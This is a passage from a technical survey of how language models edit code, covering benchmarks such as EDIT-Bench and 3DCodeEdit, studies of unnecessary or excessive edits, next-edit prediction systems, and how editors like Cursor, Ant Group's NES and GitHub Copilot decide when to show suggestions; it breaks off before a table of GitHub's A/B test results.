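The requests are much messier than CanItEdit's. Some users pasted only an error message. One asked the model to "do not use R style, use python style". Another typed only "remove", without highlighting any code. The file contained faulty functions for removing points and connections from a graph, so the user apparently wanted those functions fixed. Instructions for the hardest half of the problems are nearly five times shorter than those for the rest. This fits the results on lazy instructions, but here the edits also differ between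 the two groups.

Each model received the file, the request and the highlighted code, and had one attempt to write out the whole edited file. These are selected scores from the leaderboard of Chi and colleagues:

| Model | 108 original problems | All 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 58.3% | 56.5% |
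| o3-mini | 63.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 49.3% |

On the original problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 69. With so few problems, the margin of error is several points, so the order of the leading models means little. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5 made simple errors, such as wrong indentation, and mishandled unusual inputs. These errors, rather than weak reasoning, explain its low score.

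The leaderboard has no models released after autumn 2025, so it can't show how well late-2026 models handle such requests. Its problems are also harder than everyday requests because the team removed trivial ones. During data collection, users accepted at least one of the two answers 85.4% of the time.

Extra information about the location didn't always help. Five of the seven models tested did better with the highlighted code than without it, by up to 3.5 points. Adding the cursor position had mixed effects. Kimi K2 gained nearly 2 points, but GLM-4.6 fell from 56.5% to 44.8%. The cursor may be a poor guide once the user has highlighted the relevant code.

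*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score of 68.6%, on 445 of the 540 problems. Its system splits the work between a model that plans the edit, one that writes it and one that runs the tests. If a test fails, the system sends a report of the failure back for up to three more attempts, so the feedback comes from the same benchmark tests that determine the score. Without the extra attempts, it would have solved about 51%. In the notation P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H), the system receives evidence of failure (F) as well as the request (I), while the models on the leaderboard receive no F beyond any error message in the request.

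### What the benchmarks leave out

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, searched about 180 code benchmarks for those that test a range of edits with instructions written by people. Only CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench qualified. They then audited both benchmarks, using the 108 original problems for EDIT-Bench.

More than 90% of the problems in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench are in Python, and none are in TypeScript, the most used language on GitHub. Work on websites and servers makes up 46% of the activity recorded by Copilot Arena, a project that collected code completions from developers. Such work makes up 24% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit, where 69% of the problems concern algorithms. Neither benchmark includes edits to documentation or build settings. These comparisons are rough because people may ask for different things in a written request than they accept as a completion,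 and because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the problems into categories.

The tests differ more than the subjects do:

| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median share of the file that the tests run | 100% | 40% |
| Confirmed that the old code fails | Yes | No |
| Problems that share their code with another problem | 6 of 105 | 31 of 108 |

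Fourteen EDIT-Bench problems have only one test each. EDIT-Bench has no published solutions, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used models' passing answers to measure how much code the tests run.

They also examined the 15 problems that none of 40 models had solved, and traced 11 of the failures to faults in the benchmark. One test required a program to accept 5 as the sum 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², which is 7. Seven models failed because their code correctly rejected the sum. In another problem, the tests needed a file that the benchmark never copied to the right folder. The tests for a third problem searched the code for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`, the kind of check the team had disliked in the coding agent's tests, and so rejected a standard way of logging errors that didn't contain it.

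Removing the 11 faulty problems would raise Claude Sonnet 4's score on the originals from 66.7% to about 74%. The true effect could be larger or smaller, since the audit looked for such faults only in problems that every model had failed.

The models were at fault in the other four failures. In one, the developer asked for a new method that saves a table to a file, and five of the 12 best models also deleted the existing method that prints it. In another, the developer asked for code that keeps working while it waits for a web page. Ten of the 12 models added the keywords for this but left in a call that blocks the program.

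### Did anything else change?

The deleted printing method is a different sort of mistake from a missing feature, and it needs a different test. Suppose a developer asks for `last_n` to return an empty list when n is 0. A test of the edit calls the function with n = 0. A test of preservation calls it with other values and checks that the results are the same as before:

- where the request calls for new behaviour, c′(x) should equal the new desired output;
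- everywhere else, c′(x) should equal c(x), the output of the old code.

The old code supplies the expected answers for the second check, so evaluators can produce many such tests cheaply. They are easy to neglect, though, because an edit can look finished without them. A model might write this:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    if n <= 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
```

The function now returns an empty list for n = 0, as requested. It also returns an empty list for n = −1, where the old code returned everything except the first element. This second change may be an improvement, but nobody asked for it, and another part of the program might rely on the old result.

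One EDIT-Bench problem asks for "dropout" layers, which switch off parts of a neural network at random during training. The tests count those layers, so a model could add them correctly, also change the size of the network's filters, and still pass. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 39 problems whose tests ran less than three-quarters of the changed lines. Based on a language model's labels, they judged that 59% of those test suites would miss an unwanted change elsewhere in the file. This figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

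Cassano and colleagues had tried to measure unnecessary code with a metric called ExcessCode. They describe it as the fraction of changed lines that the tests never run, averaged over the answers that pass. Suppose the model adds a check that nobody requested:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    if n < 0:
        raise ValueError("n must not be negative")
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
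```

If no test uses a negative n, the `raise` line never runs. It is one of four added lines, so ExcessCode should be 0.25.

The published values don't fit this description, because they range from 0 to 2.79 and a fraction can't exceed 1. The paper's appendix prints the code for the calculation but gives no unit. The code divides the number of lines that never ran by the number of lines in the whole diff, including unchanged ones, which would give 1/6 in this example. That ratio can't exceed 1 either, because every line of the new code appears in the diff. The values are probably percentages, so GPT-4's 0.15 on descriptive instructions would mean 0.15%. Running the printed code can't confirm this, because it would stop with an error when taking the length of a Python object that has none.

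ExcessCode detects only code that doesn't run. The version of `last_n` with `n <= 0` would score a perfect 0, and so would a complete rewrite in a different style. The differences between models are also mostly within the margin of error. EditCoder's 33-billion-parameter model scored 0.33 ± 0.21 and its base model scored 0.53 ± 0.24, which is weak evidence that the training made edits more concise.

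### Edits that are larger than they need to be

A more direct method is to compare the size of the model's edit with that of the smallest edit that works. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. They asked models to fix each function and measured how many tokens each passing answer changed beyond that repair, as a share of the function's length.

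One bug needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and new ways of handling missing data. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests. Mistakes in slices, like the one in `last_n`, led to the largest excess edits of any bug type, even though models repaired them 87% of the time.

Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 19.5% to 13.1% of the function's length and raised the share of functions repaired by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell from 29.9% to 15.9% for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

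In a manual review of 100 large edits, about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternative repairs. Some unnecessary changes also affect what the program does. Among 530 passing repairs with especially large edits, GPT-5.5 labelled 35% as changing the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests didn't catch.

Training can also make edits smaller, depending on the method. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on examples of minimal repairs, it fixed 93% of bugs of the types it had seen but only 46% of bugs of new types. With reinforcement learning that rewarded small, correct repairs, the model fixed 78% of bugs of new types, with an average excess of 5%. These experiments cover only bug fixing, where a smallest repair exists. For a request such as "make this object-oriented", it is much harder to say which changes are necessary.

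### Checking both halves of the request

*3DCodeEdit*, published in October 2026, includes a preservation check in every task. In its 2,592 tasks, models edit programs that build objects in Blender, a 3D graphics program, for example to make the back of an armchair taller or turn the chair into a rocking chair. Software runs the old and new programs and draws each object from six fixed angles. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then compares the pictures against a checklist, with one item for each requested change and one for keeping the rest of the object intact. An edit succeeds only if it passes every item. On a sample of 210 items, Gemini agreed with a human judge 90.4% of the time.

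The checklist allows many correct answers, since "taller" doesn't specify a height. It covers only the result, so it wouldn't detect a model needlessly rewriting the code behind an unchanged leg.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 69.9%, followed by GPT-6.1-sol at 69.1%. The average over 17 models was 37%. Larger edits were much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of edits to a single feature, such as the height of one part, but on only 58.6% of edits that reorganised how several parts fit together. On a subset of 312 tasks, the best score rose from 9.0% for models available in November 2024 to 40.1% in March 2026 and 67.6% in September 2026.

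In *3DCodeEdit*, models rarely failed because they misunderstood the instruction. Misunderstanding was the first error in 11% of the weakest models' failures and 7% of the strongest models' failures. The strongest models' most common problem was code that ran and changed the right parts but produced the wrong shape, such as a new part floating in the air. *3DCodeEdit* screened its instructions for ambiguity and rewrote 787 of them, so these results apply to clear requests and not to vague ones like "remove".

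GPT-6.1-sol did much better when it had a description of what had gone wrong. It succeeded on 64.7% of the subset at the first attempt, 71.5% when it could reread and revise its code, and 76.0% when it could see pictures of the result. When a weaker model examined the pictures and described how they differed from the request, GPT-6.1-sol succeeded on 85.6%.

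## How can a model edit code without being told what to change?

Without a written request, a model can work from the code alone or from the code together with the developer's recent edits. Researchers call both intrinsic editing. Cassano and colleagues cited as examples CodeEditor, which can edit from the code alone, and GrACE, which also uses earlier edits.

### Editing from the code alone

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CodeEditor*, trained a small model, with 60 million parameters, to restore code that another model had altered. They took about 1.5 million Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular GitHub projects and prepared each one as follows:

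1. They blanked out random stretches of one to six tokens, about 30% of the method in total.
2. CodeGPT, an earlier code model, ranked several ways to fill each blank.
3. They skipped the original text and used the highest-ranked alternative, such as `int` where the programmer had written `String[]`.
4. CodeEditor received the altered method and learned to write the original.

Unlike a fill-in-the-middle model, CodeEditor gets no markers, so it has to find the altered code as well as correct it. The alterations are also plausible, because CodeGPT ranked them highly.

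CodeEditor started as a copy of CodeT5, a model that had learned mainly by filling blanks. To check that any gain didn't come just from longer training, Li and colleagues also gave CodeT5 the same number of extra steps on its original tasks. They then trained all the models on real edits from GitHub and measured exact match:

| Test | CodeT5 | CodeT5 with extra training | CodeEditor |
|---|---|---|---|
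| Short methods, code only | 20.4% | 20.4% | 23.4% |
| Medium-length methods, code only | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| Smaller set with comments | 26.9% | 25.5% | 29.4% |
| Larger set with comments | 7.8% | 8.3% | 9.9% |

The new training task helped on all four tests, while more of the old training made little difference. Before training on any real edits, CodeEditor got 1,113 of about 30,900 right (3.6%), while CodeT5 got none.

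In the last two rows, the model also received a code review comment describing the change, so these rows are not intrinsic editing. The comment is a written request, which is I in P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H). In one case, the comment explained that a call to `requireNonNull` was unnecessary because `copyOf` already checked for missing values. CodeEditor removed only that call, while CodeT5 removed two others as well. The table can't show how much a comment helps, because the tests with and without comments use different edits.

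The code alone may not show what edit is needed. In one failure, a developer had deleted the line `reloadtime.cancel();`, but CodeEditor changed it to `reloadtime.cancel(true);`. Li and colleagues suggest that the model made this mistake because it rarely saw whole statements deleted in training and had no comment to guide it. Someone reading only the method couldn't have known that the line was unnecessary either.

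CodeEditor's training has another limitation. Every altered method differs from its original, so the model never practises leaving good code as it is.

### Adding the developer's earlier edits

Gupta and colleagues also give the model some of the edits that came before. They write the task as P(vₙ | L, vₙ₋₁, Δ¹, …, Δᵐ) and illustrate it with a C# file. The developer first makes the program catch a more specific kind of error, on line 250:

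```diff
-catch (Exception)
+catch (SerializationException)
```

The cursor then moves to line 3, among the statements that import libraries. C# needs another import before it can recognise the new name, so the right edit is:

```diff
 using System.Linq;
+using System.Runtime.Serialization;
 using System.Text;
```

The symbols in the formula correspond to parts of this example:

- vₙ₋₁ is the current file, with the new exception type but without the import.
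- L is the location to change, line 3.
- Δ¹ is the earlier edit on line 250. It is the only one here, so m = 1.
- vₙ is the file with the import added, which the model has to predict.

In principle, a model could work out the import without the earlier edit, Δ¹, because the current file already contains `SerializationException`, but that one word is almost 250 lines away. Without the earlier edit, Codex proposed two unrelated imports, and the right one wasn't among its first five suggestions even when it had all 250 lines. With the earlier edit and only four or five lines of surrounding code, its first suggestion was correct.

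Gupta and colleagues used Codex's fill-in-the-middle mode to edit code without instructions. The prompt has a "before" section with the old code and an empty "after" section for the model to fill. The earlier edits come after these sections, in the same layout. Because the software replaces the old code with whatever the model writes, the model can change or delete code, which ordinary gap-filling doesn't allow.

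Two older systems could not make this edit. C3PO, the model from *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes*, builds new code only from pieces of the existing code and the nearby edits, and the name of the missing library appeared in neither. Overwatch learns rules such as "after a change like this, make a change like that" from recorded editing sessions, but none of its roughly 50 published rules fit this edit.

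A system can also make mistakes by following an earlier edit too literally. In another example, a developer replaced `ex` with `ex.Output` on a line that contained `diff.AfterFile`, then moved up to a similar line that contained `diff.BeforeFile`. Overwatch proposed `ex.Output` again. Codex, which was given the surrounding code as well as the edit, correctly wrote `ex.Input`.

### How much the earlier edits help

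Gupta and colleagues tested models with and without earlier edits on data from both older systems. The C3PO test has about 5,900 changes from popular C# projects, each with the other edits that the same commit made within ten lines. The Overwatch test has 1,048 moments from recorded editing sessions at which one of Overwatch's rules applied. These are the exact-match scores:

| Model | C3PO test, no earlier edits | C3PO test, with them | Overwatch test, no earlier edits | Overwatch test, with them |
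|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, prompted | 37.1% | 67.9% | 31.8% | 49.1% |
| CodeT5, trained on C# edits | 64.5% | 74.2% | 22.3% | 34.0% |
| CodeT5, trained further on data like the test's | 73.5% | 81.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| C3PO | – | 53.2% | – | 10.5% |
| Overwatch | – | – | – | 38.2% |

Earlier edits raised every model's score on both tests by 7 to 31 points. They don't explain the whole lead over C3PO, because CodeT5 beat it on C3PO's own test even without them, probably because CodeT5 is about 300 times larger and had seen far more code. Earlier edits mattered more on the Overwatch test, where Codex scored below Overwatch without them and 11 points above it with them.

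The gain could come simply from seeing some examples of edits, whether or not they have anything to do with the next one. To find out, Gupta and colleagues replaced the nearby edits in Codex's prompts with others:

| Edits in the prompt | Exact match on the C3PO test |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Random edits of any kind | 43–44% |
| Random edits of the test's kind, from other projects | 55.8% |
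| Random edits of the test's kind, from the same project | 64.9% |
| The real nearby edits | 67.9% |

They conclude that the relevance of the edits is crucial, but much of that relevance is unrelated to the developer's intentions. The C3PO test filters out several kinds of edit, including simple renamings and pure deletions. Examples from unrelated projects that had passed the same filter gave Codex 19 of its 31 points, presumably by showing it what sort of change to expect. Another 9 points came from using the same project, and only the last 3 from using the nearby edits. The particular edit clearly matters in a case like the missing import, which needs new words, but the C3PO test excludes such cases because C3PO couldn't handle them. On changes that needed new words, CodeT5 scored 17.6% with earlier edits and 10.3% without.

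### Two meanings of "without instruction"

In the general notation, CodeEditor's code-only task is P(c′ | c), while GrACE's is P(c′ | c, L, H). The only thing they have in common is that neither includes a written request, I. Researchers still tend to group them. For example, *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) lists both among models of code changes, along with CoditT5, which was pre-trained for editing, and Coeditor, which uses diffs from across a repository.

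A model given only the code of `last_n` would add the guard if its training had taught it that programmers often correct this kind of slice. If it is also given the earlier edit to `last_lines`, it has a precedent that shows what this programmer is doing now.

GrACE also has an advantage unrelated to intent, because its input includes the location of the edit, which CodeEditor has to find. The programming languages and the selection of edits also differ, so CodeEditor's 23% isn't comparable to GrACE's 82%.

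A commit records which lines changed but not the order in which the developer changed them, so some of the "earlier" edits in the C3PO test may have come after the edit that the model had to predict. The Overwatch test doesn't have this problem, because its recordings preserve the order.

### Predicting the place as well

In next-edit prediction, the model receives the code and the recent edits and has to work out both where the next change belongs and what it should be. This corresponds to P(c′ | c, H). Lu and colleagues built training data for the task from CommitPackFT, the collection of commits that Cassano and colleagues had also used. They kept a commit only if it met four conditions:

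- It changed at least two separate places, so that one edit could serve as history for another.
- No single edit was longer than five lines.
- All the edits fell within 80 lines of each other.
- The commit only added lines and deleted none.

Of about 154,000 commits in seven programming languages, 3,955 passed. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the last edit in each followed logically from the others, which left 3,211. For example, it would reject a commit that raised a version number and corrected the author's email address, because the second change can't be predicted from the first.

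These conditions exclude many of the edits that make the task useful. Modifying a line counts as deleting one, so the fourth condition excludes renaming a variable, one of the uses that Lu and colleagues mention. It also excludes the one-line repair of `last_n`, but not the guard. Lu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that developers work from the top of a file to the bottom. The conditions exclude the missing import in the C# file because the first edit replaces a line, and the second is 247 lines away and higher up in the file.

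For the benchmark, they applied the same rules to projects outside the training data and chose 30 commits by hand for each language, 210 in all. They used four measures:

- *Exact match* requires the model's whole output to be identical to the developer's next version.
- *Partial match* requires the developer's edit to be among the model's edits, even if the model also changed something else.
- *Position match* requires an edit in the right place, whatever it says.
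- For the fourth measure, another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the prediction is right.

The general-purpose models received one worked example in the prompt. The Qwen models had trained on the 3,211 commits.

| Model | Exact match | Partial match | Position match | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.7% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 62.4% | 76.2% | 68.6% |
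| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.9% | 55.2% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 45.7% | 65.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.1% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained for the task | 51.4% | 52.4% | 73.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained for the task | 37.6% | 44.3% | 64.8% | 49.0% |

The larger Qwen model ranks first by exact match, although Claude 4 Sonnet produced the developer's edit more often, in 144 of the 210 cases compared with Qwen's 110. Claude ranks lower because it also changed something else in 46 of its 144 cases, while Qwen did so in only two of its 110. Every training example had exactly one edit remaining, and Qwen evidently learned to make one edit and stop. Some of Claude's additional edits may have been useful, but exact match counts them all as failures.

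Lu and colleagues point to the gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku's position match and its exact match as a sign that finding where to edit and writing the code are separate skills. But in 26 of the roughly 47 points between them, Haiku wrote the right code in the right place and also changed something else. In the remaining 20 or so, it found the right place but wrote something different from the developer.

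Finding where to edit is harder when the next edit could be anywhere in a large project. One component of the system in *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* marks the lines of a passage that need editing. Its accuracy was 93.5%, but most lines don't need a change, so a model can score well by marking very few. Of the lines it marked, 69.6% were right, and it found 67.9% of those that the developers had edited. For an earlier system, CoEdPilot, these figures were 48.4% and 61.8%.

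### When more than one edit would be right

Exact match rejects other ways of writing the same edit. It also assumes that only one edit can come next, but developers can often make the same changes in several orders. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditFlow*, describe a commit that adds a parameter to a function call in the terminal program kitty. The change requires eight edits in four files. After editing the call, a developer might naturally move to either the first line of the function's definition or the code inside it. A benchmark with a single expected edit would count one of these as wrong. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the model every edit in the commit except the last, but a code editor has to make suggestions much earlier.

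Liu and colleagues instead mark which edits in a commit lead naturally to which others. Their software replays the commit step by step, asks a coding assistant for suggestions at each step and sorts them into four groups. They tried this with two assistants on 50 Python commits:

| Suggested edit | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from an edit already made ("keep") | 28.2% | 34.2% |
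| Belongs to the commit but comes too early ("jump") | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Undoes an edit already made ("revert") | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Does not belong to the commit ("break") | 55.5% | 51.2% |

This method accepts several next edits, but only ones that the developer eventually made, so a sensible improvement that the developer never thought of counts as a "break". The assistants went wrong more often than not, even though they also received a form of instruction in the commit message, which describes the change.

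Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes tests that replay recorded editing sessions and give credit for reasonable edits, even ones no developer made. For each situation, people have labelled one or more possible suggestions as good (1 point), acceptable (0.1) or bad (0). A suggestion that matches a labelled one gets the same score. Otherwise, a language model scores it, using the labelled suggestions as examples. The results therefore depend on the judgement of the labellers and the scoring model.

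*Edit Recommendation* (2026) has a model predict the user's next request in a chat instead of the edit itself. A judge splits the real request into requirements, and a prediction counts as correct only if it covers all of them, though the wording can differ. The task isn't specific to code, but the same scoring method could work for predicted code edits. For example, a guard for n = 0 would satisfy the requirement however the model wrote it.

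How a benchmark selects its edits also affects the scores. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Diffusion* that a left-to-right model from ByteDance scored 83.2% on the C3PO test, hardly better than CodeT5's 81.8% in 2023. They also built a test from a wider range of situations in a code editor. When an edit was needed, ByteDance's earlier production model, also left-to-right, made the right change only 45.9% of the time, and their new model reached 50.0%. Both models received the range of lines they could rewrite, so having to search the whole file can't explain the low scores.

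### Undoing what the developer has just done

Developers can ignore an irrelevant suggestion, but a suggestion to undo their last edit is worse because it contradicts the best evidence of what they want. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, ByteDance's earlier model wrongly reversed a recent change in 9.0% of the cases designed to check for this, and Mercury-Coder, a commercial diffusion model, did so in 52.5%.

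Liang and colleagues studied the problem with records of real editing. A VS Code extension saved a developer's file whenever the developer paused for a second, so the order of the edits is known. Their dataset, DECODE, has about 53,600 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers editing code that an AI model had written. The task is to predict the final version from the AI's code and the developer's first edit.

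Predicting the final version from the first edit is difficult. Half of the records last more than about 50 minutes, so the final version can include decisions the developer hadn't yet made when making that edit. The recorded files also have no tests, and text similarity is a poor measure of whether a model understood the edit. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote 15 Python problems with clearer answers and scored each prediction from 0, for undoing the developer's edit, to 3, for completing it correctly.

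Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, averaging 71% of the maximum, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 69%. Across the large general-purpose models, 71% of the errors came from undoing the developer's edit. In one problem, the developer had typed a `#` above a condition to start a comment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted the `#` and rewrote the loop.

Most of Claude's and DeepSeek's errors came when the edit left the code unfinished. Unfinished code looks like faulty code, and the most obvious repair is to restore what was there before. CodeEditor is trained to do this, since its target output is always the code before it was altered. A model that also has the edit history can, in principle, tell a developer's new line from a mistake, but these results show that models with the history don't always do so.

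Training on DECODE made small models less likely to make unnecessary changes. On average, they changed 1.5 lines needlessly, compared with 3.5 for the large models. But they sometimes changed too little, and in 26% of their errors they left the developer's unfinished edit as it was. The best of the small models scored 53%.

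## When should an editor suggest an edit, and when should it stay silent?

A failing test, a marked gap or a typed request is evidence that somebody wants a change. An editor that offers unrequested edits has no such evidence, so it has to decide whether to suggest anything. In the notation P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H), the best answer is often c′ = c, which leaves the code unchanged.

Even a correct edit can be unwelcome. Suppose a developer adds the guard to `last_lines` and then starts typing a new function further down. `last_n` may well need the same guard, but a suggestion to go there now would interrupt the developer in the middle of a word.

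An editor has to decide constantly whether to suggest an edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Cursor's prediction model, Tab, runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Most possible suggestions would not be useful. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), from the editor company JetBrains, reports that developers accept about 30% of the completions they see. JetBrains shows only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready, so developers accept about one in ten of the completions that fit.

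### The break-even point

Jackson and colleagues explain Cursor's approach with a simple set of rewards. The model earns 0.75 if the developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion above that point and otherwise stay silent. In general, if the reward is a for an accepted suggestion and −b for a rejected one, the break-even point is b/(a + b).

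The same 25% threshold can come from counting a developer's time. Suppose that reading a suggestion takes two seconds, accepted or not, and that accepting it saves eight seconds of typing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion saves 8p − 2 seconds on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. A longer suggestion that took the same two seconds to read but saved 20 seconds of typing would be worth showing above 10%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example and also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

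The 25% threshold is therefore a choice, not a finding about developers. GitHub Copilot seems to have used a lower one in 2022. An outside analysis cited by Jackson and colleagues found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. If the score was the chance of acceptance, as Jackson and colleagues guess, this threshold implies that the benefit of an accepted suggestion was almost six times the harm of a rejected one, compared with three times in Cursor's example.

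*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) defines a suggestion's value as its effect on the total time needed to write a piece of code. Because this effect is hard to measure directly, the paper relies on the fact that the value rises with the chance of acceptance and falls with the delay before the suggestion appears. Its method uses separate models to predict which suggestions will be accepted and hides those unlikely to be. The paper estimates that this would raise the acceptance rate by 7.2%.

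Instead of adding a filter, Cursor used reinforcement learning on developers' responses to train Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions. The method needs responses to the current version of the model, because data from an older version would give a misleading update. Cursor therefore releases a new version, records which suggestions developers accept and reject, and trains on the results. Releasing a version and collecting the responses takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

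The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 25%, developers would have accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 750. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and developers would accept about 253 and reject about 537.

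Nearly all of this improvement could come from withholding unwanted suggestions. If the new model had suggested the same edits as the old one, except for 21% that developers would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27% (1/0.79 = 1.27).

### Ant Group's two models

*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that more than 20,000 developers use at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The system divides the work between two models. The location model takes the current code and the recent edits and predicts where the next edit belongs (P(L | c, H)). The edit model also takes the location and writes the new code (P(c′ | c, L, H)), which is the same task as GrACE's.

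In one example, a developer adds an `aria-label`, a description for screen readers, to the shared definition of a website's buttons. NES suggests the matching change to one type of button, offers to jump to another, and then continues to the pages that use these buttons. The developer presses Tab to accept each jump or edit, and NES adds each accepted edit to the history it uses for the next prediction.

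Ant Group trained both models on recordings of its developers' editing. Each recording shows what the developer did next, but the next edit isn't always predictable. After adding a guard to `last_lines`, a developer might add one to `last_n` or start an unrelated task. Training on the unrelated edit would teach the model a connection that doesn't exist.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues at Ant Group had a language model judge whether each edit followed from the ones before it. If it did, they kept the developer's edit as the target; otherwise they relabelled the example "keep", to train the model to suggest nothing in such cases. Lu and colleagues had removed these cases from their next-edit data.

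The models first trained on these examples in the ordinary way, a step known as fine-tuning, with about 60,000 examples for location and 200,000 for edits. Reinforcement learning followed. The location model earned 1 for exactly the right place and −1 for anything else. The edit model could earn partial credit:

- 1 for code identical to the developer's;
- half the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, if the similarity was above 0.5;
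- −1 otherwise.

An edit with a similarity of 0.9 would therefore earn 0.45.

The location test covers four programming languages, each with 500 cases in which the developer moved elsewhere and 500 in which the right answer was to stay. These are the average scores:

| Model | Correct when a move was right | Correct when staying was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, prompted | 67.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 6.6% | 1.9% |
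| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning as well | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 94.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B, with reinforcement learning as well | 77.7% | 85.0% |

Claude 4 found the next location nearly as well as the small trained models, and on Python it did slightly better than the final Qwen3-4B (77.6% against 76.9%). But it apparently proposed a move in about nine out of ten cases where it should have stayed. The comparison favours the trained models, because Ant Group labelled the test cases in the same way as the training examples. Those models were trained on many thousands of examples of what counted as unpredictable, while Claude was given only a prompt.

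Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B suggest moves more often, so its score rose 3.0 points when a move was necessary and fell 7.8 points when it should have stayed. Chen, Xiao and colleagues accepted the loss, arguing that developers change location more often than they stay and that predicting a necessary move matters more than avoiding an unnecessary one.

Whether this trade-off helps overall depends on how often developers move. On the test, which had equal numbers of the two cases, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.6%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the trade-off helps only when more than 72% of situations call for a move (7.8/10.8). If an unnecessary jump is worse than a missed one, the share would have to be higher. The paper doesn't report the share in real use.

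The shift may come from the reward, which penalises an unnecessary jump no more than a missed one. The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer, and training mostly on examples that call for a jump favours jumping. In the training set Ant Group chose for the edit model, 20% of the examples left the code unchanged. If the location data had a similar mix, the shift would slightly raise the model's average reward even though it lowers accuracy on a balanced test.

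The share of unchanged examples in the fine-tuning data affects both how often an edit model correctly leaves code alone and how well it makes real edits. When that share rose from 10% to 60%, the model correctly left code alone in 96.5% of cases, up from 89.1%, but its exact-match score on real edits fell from 22.1% to 17.3%.

But reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model worse at leaving code alone. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance also rewarded exact matches, and their model correctly left code alone in 89.2% of cases before reinforcement learning and 96.4% afterwards. Its score on necessary edits rose slightly, from 49.2% to 50.0%.

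### Why GitHub's first training data failed

For Copilot's next edit suggestions, launched in February 2025, GitHub first trained a model on its own pull requests, which contain diffs that look like edits. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) reports that this model performed worse than an ordinary model with no extra training. It rarely edited unfinished code or the line the developer was typing, and often did nothing.

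GitHub gives four reasons why the data was unsuitable:

- A pull request shows the finished change but not the intermediate edits.
- It doesn't record the order of the edits.
- It contains almost no examples in which the right answer is to leave the code alone.
- It leaves out abandoned edits and half-finished rewrites.

The model probably suggested too few edits because its training data lacked intermediate states of code. Code that has reached a pull request rarely contains half-typed lines, so the model had little chance to learn what to do with them. The data also had too few examples without edits, but that shortage would normally make a model suggest too many edits.

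GitHub then recorded editing sessions from staff volunteers. A small, carefully selected set of these recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective one, and the first model trained on them beat the untrained models. Later versions also used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. Reinforcement learning let GitHub penalise bad suggestions, which ordinary training on good examples can't do, and use recordings for which nobody knew the right next edit. The grade also depended on whether the displayed diff was easy to read.

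GitHub released three major updates in 2025 and compared each one with the version then in use in an A/B test, which assigns users to two versions at random. The last column is a calculation from the first two, assuming that GitHub's figures are relative changes:

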